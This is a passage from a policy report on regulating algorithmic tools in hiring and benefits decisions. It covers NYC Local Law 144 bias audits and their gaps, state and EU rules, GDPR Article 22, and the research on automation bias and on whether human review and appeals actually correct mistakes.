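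| Allegheny County | The call and the family's records | Supervisor's approval needed to dismiss the highest scores | Didn't investigate 34% of the reports that needed approval to dismiss |
| Polish job centres | An interview with the person | Little time, and fear of supervisors | Changed under 1% of results |

Having other information about a person helps caseworkers disagree with an algorithm, but it isn't enough. Polish clerks interviewed each person and still accepted nearly every profile the algorithm assigned. Requiring caseworkers to justify a disagreement doesn't always prevent it. Workers in Allegheny County often dismissed reports against the tool's advice, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Staff may find it easier to disagree if their supervisor routinely discusses difficult cases, but they have a reason to stay quiet if the supervisor gets involved only when something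 goes wrong.

Polish clerks may be an extreme case. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline public staff and found that most combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgment. Some ignored the advice, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, though, because people may not notice that they have stopped checking the advice.

Staff seem most likely to check advice when they can see the facts behind it, know how to do the job without it, and have the time and their managers' support to disagree. They are more likely to defer when cases are piling up and only staff who change a result have to explain themselves. The evidence can't show how much each condition matters, because the settings also differed in the type of decision and the quality of the tool.

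An agency could test some of these conditions itself. It could randomly give some caseworkers fewer cases, or ask some to give a short reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. Experienced staff could then decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendations. If the caseworkers with more time disagreed with the tool more often but were no more accurate, the agency would need to improve their training or information before hiring more caseworkers.

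## What audit laws require and what they find

Many employers and agencies don't test their software voluntarily, so some governments require tests, or at least require organisations to tell people about the software. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its accompanying rules bar employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

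For the law to cover a tool, the software must produce something like a score, ranking or recommendation. A computer must also have worked out at least some of the inputs or how much each one counts. These requirements exclude kill questions and other rule engines, as well as software that only transcribes interviews.

Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the result. The law applies if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an AI score counts for 40% of a decision, the law applies when the interview and work history count for 30% each, but not when the interview counts for the other 60%.

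The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The auditor then works out the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

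The city's rules include an example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. White applicants' ratio is 0.58 compared with Hispanic applicants. The employer could publish these results and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though other discrimination laws still apply.

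The employer must publish the rates and ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but under the rules the employer doesn't have to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes a right to opt out.

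### What the required audit misses

The audit doesn't compare scores with job performance or estimate how many suitable people the tool rejects. In the city's example, nobody has to check whether "culture fit" has anything to do with the job. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not have tested for the age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly set.

The scoring rate can even miss the kind of bias the law targets. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1. But if the men's scores are more spread out, the top 100 scorers might be 75 men and 25 women. An employer that interviewed only those 100 would select women at a third of the rate for men, and the published audit would show no difference.

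Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found that 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This doesn't mean that half of the tools were biased, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

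Missing data can also hide bias. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If another 20 Black applicants didn't state their race and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question and the tool rejected them all. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others.

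Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rules allow test data if an employer doesn't have enough real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores usually produce similar results for every group, whatever the tool would have done.

The rules also let employers share an audit that combines data from several companies. Gerchick and colleagues found reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington that seemed to include some of the same results. Companies may use different cut-off scores, so someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from the combined figures how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

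### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 14 of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time had published an audit.

An employer might have no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, because it gives the score slightly less weight than the interview, or because it is ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so these figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell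 University graduates, so the results may differ for other kinds of work.

Employers have a reason not to publish bad results, because rejected applicants could use them in a discrimination lawsuit. The city's fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues estimate that an employer could pay at most $547,500 in fines in a year, while a lawsuit could cost far more. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but this may partly reflect which employers chose to publish.

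The law has also led some employers to stop using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. An employer that went back to unstructured interviews may now choose less accurately, and nobody will audit those interviews for bias.

### How the city has enforced the law

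The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, and it has received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review suggesting one reason. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. So the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are following the law.

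DLA Piper reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had published an audit. The comparison shows that the city's checks were weak, but it does not cover employers that publish no audit.

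The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. This is a serious gap, because an applicant who never received a notice may not know there is anything to complain about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

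Enforcement may become stricter anyway. In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget, and it now has a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. More investigators could help with null compliance if they ask employers that have no audit how those employers use their software.

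### Rules in California, Illinois and Colorado

Some state laws cover more tools or more groups of people than New York City's law does, but none of these state laws requires a published annual bias audit.

| Rules | Start date | Main duties | Must the employer show that the tool works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Annual bias audit, published results, notice | No |
| California employment regulations | October 2025 | No unlawful discrimination, records kept for four years | Only to defend a tool that puts a protected group at a disadvantage |
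| Illinois | January 2026 | No discriminatory effects, notice | No general duty |
| California privacy regulations | January 2027 for automated decisions | Notice, access to information, opt-out, risk assessment | Only to use an exception to the opt-out |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | No |

The California Civil Rights Council's employment regulations apply even to software that only helps a person decide, so an employer can't avoid them by giving the software's score less weight. They also cover age and disability discrimination. Employers don't have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did and how good the tests were.

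The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations let people opt out of some automated decisions. An employer can refuse an opt-out request if it uses the tool only to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Of the state and city rules compared here, this exception comes closest to requiring that tools be valid. But the rules on automated decisions apply only when software replaces human judgment, or nearly does, so employers again have some discretion over whether they are covered.

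Illinois bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also notify employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that the state's human rights department was supposed to specify when and how to give notice, but postponed those rules in June 2026. The law is in force, but employers don't yet know exactly what a proper notice looks like.

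Colorado has moved away from audits. Its 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments and risk management programmes, but lawmakers replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws and lists no such requirements in the new one. Organisations must now tell people before using automated software in an important decision, and give them information within 30 days if the result goes against them. They must also keep records for at least three years, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

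The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers public benefits as well as jobs, but how far it applies to benefits is less clear. It refers to decisions by "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a contractor better than a state agency. It also excludes some fraud-prevention software, so a risk score used only to choose which claims to investigate might not be covered, even if an investigation delayed someone's payment.

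The start of enforcement is also uncertain. The company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and a court order suspended enforcement of both versions. According to LawFuel, the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI will make once the state finishes its detailed rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension was still in place in October. The state held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October, so the suspension could easily last past the law's start date of 1 January 2027.

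### Rules for public agencies in Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government has required algorithmic impact assessments since it adopted its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. A department must answer about 100 questions before it uses software to make or support a decision about someone. Some questions cover risk, such as how long a decision's effects last and whether people can reverse them, and others cover what the department has done to reduce that risk. The answers put the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require more safeguards. For example, an expert must review any system at level II or above. The department must publish the assessment.

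The department scores itself, which gives it some influence over the result. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the system's risk score falls by 15%. This could move a system just inside level III down to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Because the assessment is public, outsiders can at least question the answers.

The US Office of Management and Budget puts more emphasis on testing. Its April 2025 memo on federal use of AI gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes software that is a principal basis for decisions about access to important government services. Agencies must test the software before using it, in a way that reflects how it will perform in practice. They must also assess its likely benefits and harms, have someone who didn't develop the software review the assessment,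 and monitor the results. If an agency can't meet the requirements, it must stop using the software or obtain a waiver.

A Canadian department could answer every question in the directive's impact assessment honestly and still know little about its system's error rate, although the directive also requires it to check the data for bias and monitor outcomes. Agencies following the OMB memo are more likely to find out that software doesn't work, but the memo lets them decide what counts as a principal basis for a decision, much as New York lets employers decide how much weight to give a score. Both policies cover only national government bodies, so neither would have applied to Michigan's MiDAS or its AI case reader.

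### The UK regulator's audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO instead carried out voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. According to the National Law Review, the auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part (ICO, 2024).

Many providers monitored their tools for accuracy and bias and corrected problems, but some had not tested accuracy properly, according to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) adds that some tools guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out applicants with protected characteristics. A Local Law 144 audit could miss that filter, because a recruiter's search setting isn't a score or prediction.

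A New York auditor who is missing some applicants' demographic data might guess it from their names, but wrong guesses would put people in the wrong groups and could hide a real difference between those groups.

Unlike applicants, the ICO could examine how the products worked and what data they collected. But it audited only companies that agreed to take part, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes that the audits left out generative AI, so we can learn little from them about recruiters who paste CVs into a chatbot. The number of recommendations doesn't measure how often the tools make errors, since one recommendation could concern a badly worded privacy notice and another an untested tool.

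### Catching a tool that cannot judge applicants

A tool like Grok 3, which barely distinguished between CVs in Webster's tests, would probably pass a Local Law 144 audit. If its scores varied slightly at random, about half of each group would score above the median, and the impact ratios would be close to 1.

An auditor could identify such a tool with Webster's test of mismatched CVs, which needs no data about real applicants and no access to the model's code. But the test detects only very bad tools. An employer has to compare scores with later job performance to find unsuitable tools that are less bad.

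That comparison is much harder for a small company. An employer needs scores and performance ratings for about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.3 at the usual significance level. It needs more if everyone it hired scored high. A vendor could combine data from many customers, but the result might not apply to an employer with different jobs. A law could reasonably require the simple test from everyone and the full study only from vendors and large employers.

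Businesses also object to the cost of lighter rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado hasn't estimated what its rules will cost, and asks for at least a year to comply after the state completes them. The request for an estimate is fair, but the estimate should also include the losses bad tools cause, both to employers, who hire the wrong people, and to the applicants they reject.

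Access to data is a harder problem, because the auditor, like the employer, usually can't inspect a rented tool. New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The OMB memo suggests a partial solution for federal agencies that can't see the code. They can send the software test cases and study the results, or give the vendor data to run. The first method is safer, because a vendor that runs the test itself could adjust the software beforehand.

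Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise the companies that pay them. New York bars an auditor from owning shares in a client, but the client still chooses the auditor and can hire another next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which it failed a tool. This could be because employers don't publish failed audits, so it doesn't prove the auditor was too lenient.

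There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing who pays the auditor can help. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors whom factories had chosen and paid, and the factories then polluted less. New York could try the same with hiring tools by collecting a fee from employers and assigning the auditors itself, but it would first have to find out which employers use the tools.

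## Human review and the right to challenge a decision

An audit can show how a tool treats thousands of people, but it doesn't correct a mistake about any one of them. To correct individual mistakes, most laws rely on a person to check the result or a procedure for challenging it. Under European law, the main question is whether a person took a real part in the decision. US law gives benefits claimants a right to notice and a hearing, but gives job applicants much less protection.

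### When a score counts as a decision in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law's introductory notes give online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated benefits decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

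A company may seem able to avoid a rule on decisions made "solely" by automated means by having software produce a score and an employee act on it. After a lender refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighed her data. It argued that the lenders who bought its scores made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because the credit agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

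The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, or to the many managers who never look at low-scoring candidates. But the case would be harder to prove, because employers reject most applicants whatever method they use. An applicant would need to show that people with low scores were much less likely to be hired than people with high scores, or that nobody read the low scorers' applications.

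A decision isn't necessarily human just because an employee took part in it. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app over alleged fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their review was more than symbolic.

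People also have a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled for a customer in Austria who was refused a contract by a phone company after an automated credit check. It held that the explanation must cover how the company actually used the person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough. One acceptable way to do this is to say how different data would have changed the result. A rejected applicant could use such an explanation to spot a missing qualification.

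The EU may soon loosen Article 22. The European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Employers might use this to justify automatic screening, though applicants could still ask for human intervention. Member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, and the European Parliament should agree its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two reach a deal, the current Article 22 applies.

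### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to filter applications or evaluate candidates, or if public authorities use it to decide who can get or keep essential benefits and who must repay them.

Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. A separate article requires the employer or agency to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. People affected by a decision can ask what part the AI played in it.

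Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy by itself. In Skitka's research, training people about the bias reduced commission errors (following a tool's wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the tool didn't flag). Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many of a tool's mistakes a reviewer has to catch.

The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not apply to a scheme like Robodebt or MiDAS, although both did far more damage than most AI tools in this field. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

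The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July (described by Cooley) postponed them, giving employers and agencies more time to prepare. The rules for employment and essential services now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Tools already on the market by then get a grace period, and many will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

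### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and allow organisations to make most significant decisions automatically, without needing one of the three EU exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as someone's health or ethnicity.

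When there was no "meaningful human involvement" in a decision, the organisation must tell people about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. In judging whether human involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

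A weakness of this approach is that the organisation first decides whether its own staff were meaningfully involved. Many employers that spoke to the ICO were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, and an employer that doesn't realise this won't offer applicants a review. Benefits agencies can also overrate their staff's involvement, as HMRC arguably did when it suspended Child Benefit payments.

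### Notice and hearings for US benefits claimants

In the United States, the main protection comes from the Constitution, which bars the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. It reasoned that someone who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they wait, and that this makes it harder to fight the decision.

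The Court required the agency to give advance notice with detailed reasons. The recipient must be allowed to bring a lawyer, speak in person, present evidence and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official must then decide based on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons. Arkansas nurses could explain only that the computer had made the decision, which does not meet these requirements.

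Not every benefit gets the same protection. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a hearing. It weighed the harm to the person, the risk of a mistake, how much a further safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. The two sides disagreed about how often officials were wrong, with figures ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of certain appealed decisions. The Court said that statistics alone are rarely a satisfactory measure of a procedure's fairness.

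Under SNAP rules, a state must normally give a household at least ten days' notice before it cuts or stops benefits during an approved period. If the household asks for a hearing within the notice period, it can keep its existing benefits until the hearing is decided. It may have to repay them if it loses, which could discourage a poor family from appealing even when it has a good case. First-time applicants don't have this protection because they have no benefits to keep.

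Federal law also requires that the staff who certify a household's eligibility for SNAP be public employees hired under a merit system. The state therefore cannot leave certification to a contractor's software. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a claim or specify what the employee must look at, so someone who approved a screenful of automated results every minute might still comply.

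Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefits claimants, told Michigan Advance that people have a constitutional right to human review "at some point". She said that with MiDAS, they could get it only by appealing to a judge, and that the review was meaningless because nobody could explain the software's findings.

### California's rules on discipline and dismissal

The Constitution's guarantee of due process doesn't apply to private employers, but California's SB 947 creates a limited right to human review at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring.

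*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. If that person can't, or concludes that the result is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the worker written notice that the decision was based mainly on software, and the worker can ask for a description of the data about them that the software used.

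An analysis for the California State Assembly in June 2026 described the bill as requiring independent corroboration. The final law is weaker because it lets the reviewer rely only on the data that the software used. If a faulty scanner records that a warehouse worker packed 40 boxes an hour instead of 80, a reviewer who looks only at the scanner's data will confirm the mistake, though counting the boxes or asking the supervisor might reveal it.

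Under SB 947, once the authorities show that an automated system was involved, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that a union federation sponsored the law and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

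### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can do things research suggests they can't, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting its bias.

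Green also argues that the rules legitimise tools that governments should not be using. An official who worries that a risk score is unreliable can approve it anyway, because a caseworker will supposedly catch the mistakes. If the caseworker misses one, the agency can blame the caseworker, and the vendor can say its product only gave advice. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, also conclude that requiring a human in the loop is not enough, because people who screened CVs with a biased tool adopted its bias.

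Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they must show that one is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then reject the plan.

The main reply is that review can work if the reviewer has independent information, enough time and the authority to disagree. HMRC's pilot and Allegheny County's hotline are examples, because staff in both could compare the software's result with other records.

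Research on a wider range of tasks supports this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when the people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. A reviewer is more likely to be better than the tool if the reviewer has information the tool lacks.

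This reply doesn't justify most of the existing rules, because they don't guarantee those conditions. HMRC had an effective check but dropped it when experienced staff ran short. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable even for an agency that believes in human review, and the evidence need not be expensive to collect.

### Ways to make review more effective

Employers and agencies could change how reviewers work, or limit the damage when a review fails. Researchers have tested some of these ideas, but mostly on volunteers doing tasks other than reviewing hiring or benefits decisions.

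| Design | What it is meant to improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the score | Independence from the tool | Fewer mistakes from bad advice in experiments |
| Insert cases with known errors | Attention, and measurement of it | Helped in visual searches; apparently untested in hiring or benefits |
| Track overrides and how often they are right | Detection of too much or too little trust | No known trial |
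| Keep paying until the check is complete | Harm from wrong flags | No known trial, but the cost is easy to estimate |
| Explain the reasons | Ability to check the result | Mixed |

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, had people judge defendants in fictitious criminal cases. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy more if they saw it before making their own judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that making people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance compared with showing them the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and busy staff may therefore look for ways round them.

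An invented example shows the value of independent review. A tool is right about 900 of 1,000 claims. A caseworker who judges the same claims without the tool is right about 800, and the caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The two agree on 740 claims and are both wrong on 20 of those. A second caseworker settles the 260 disagreements and gets 85% of them right, making 39 more mistakes. The total is 59 mistakes, compared with 100 for the tool alone.

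The method improves on the tool only if the second caseworker is right in more than 69% of the disagreements. If the tool and the first caseworker rely on the same faulty wage record, they will make the same mistake and nobody will look at the claim again. The method also takes a lot of staff time, since someone has to read all 1,000 files.

Inserting known errors addresses a different problem, which is that people stop noticing things they rarely see. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the problem with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons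 to luggage scans.

A benefits agency could test whether reviewers rely too much on automated recommendations by giving them invented files, as long as it removed the files before they affected any payments. Some files would need correct recommendations, or reviewers could score well by rejecting everything. If a reviewer followed 30 of 50 wrong recommendations, their estimated rate of over-reliance would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the agency should combine results from several reviewers before changing its procedures.

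To find out how many overrides were right, the agency would need a blind second review of a sample of cases. Counting overrides takes less work but doesn't show whether they were correct. The sample should include accepted recommendations, because reviewing only the overrides would miss the wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted.

Continuing payments during a check greatly reduces the harm from a wrong flag, though it doesn't make anyone more accurate. HMRC found about 9,500 ineligible claims in its Child Benefit rollout. Paying each of these families for one child for another 13 weeks would have cost about £3.3 million, some of which HMRC could have reclaimed. That is a small part of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved, and more than 14,000 eligible families would have kept their payments.

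Explaining an AI's answer can increase or reduce over-reliance on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer easier to check. This suggests that a caseworker needs the pay record behind a flag more than a paragraph about why the claim looks risky. The claimant needs it too, since they may be the only person who knows that the record belongs to someone else. No published trial seems to have measured whether such explanations help claimants get wrong benefits decisions corrected.

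### Why appeals correct only some mistakes

If review fails, the person affected has to challenge the result, and few people do. In the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2023 that patients appealed 11% of refusals by the private plans that run much of Medicaid. These figures cover decisions made by people as well as by software, and the last column multiplies the other two:

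| Decision | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all such decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, care refused in advance, 2023 | 12% | Over 80% | About 10% |
| Medicaid plans, care refused in advance, 2019 | 11% | 36% | About 4% |
| Marketplace insurance, denied claims, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% | Under 0.5% |
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | 7% | 64% | About 5% |

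Michigan provides unusually direct evidence that appeals can leave many errors uncorrected. Judges reversed or dismissed only about 5% of the fraud findings, but the agency later overturned 70% of those that nobody had appealed, so almost all of the corrections came from the agency's own review.

An appeal requires several steps, and people drop out at each one. Suppose software wrongly ends benefits for 1,000 people. If 80% of them read the notice, half of those readers realise the decision is wrong, and 60% of that half appeal in time, there will be 240 appeals. If 80% of the appeals succeed, 192 people get their benefits back. If the agency made its notices clear enough for 80% of readers to recognise the mistake, that number would rise to about 307 without any change to the hearings.

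Some people are more likely than others to give up on challenging a decision. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people accused of fraud through MiDAS, told Michigan Advance that benefits claimants have the least access to legal help, and that some have no computer or can't meet tight deadlines. Someone who is ill or has just lost their income may be harmed most by a mistake and also be least able to contest it.

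Job applicants are usually in an even weaker position than benefits claimants. Employers seldom say in a rejection email that software was involved, and applicants can't compare their scores with anyone else's. Even if a challenge succeeds, the employer may have already filled the job.

A successful appeal normally changes only one person's result, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did. Whenever an appeal exposes a fault in the software or the data, the law could require the agency to search for everyone affected by the same error. This would help protect people who don't appeal, who are the majority.
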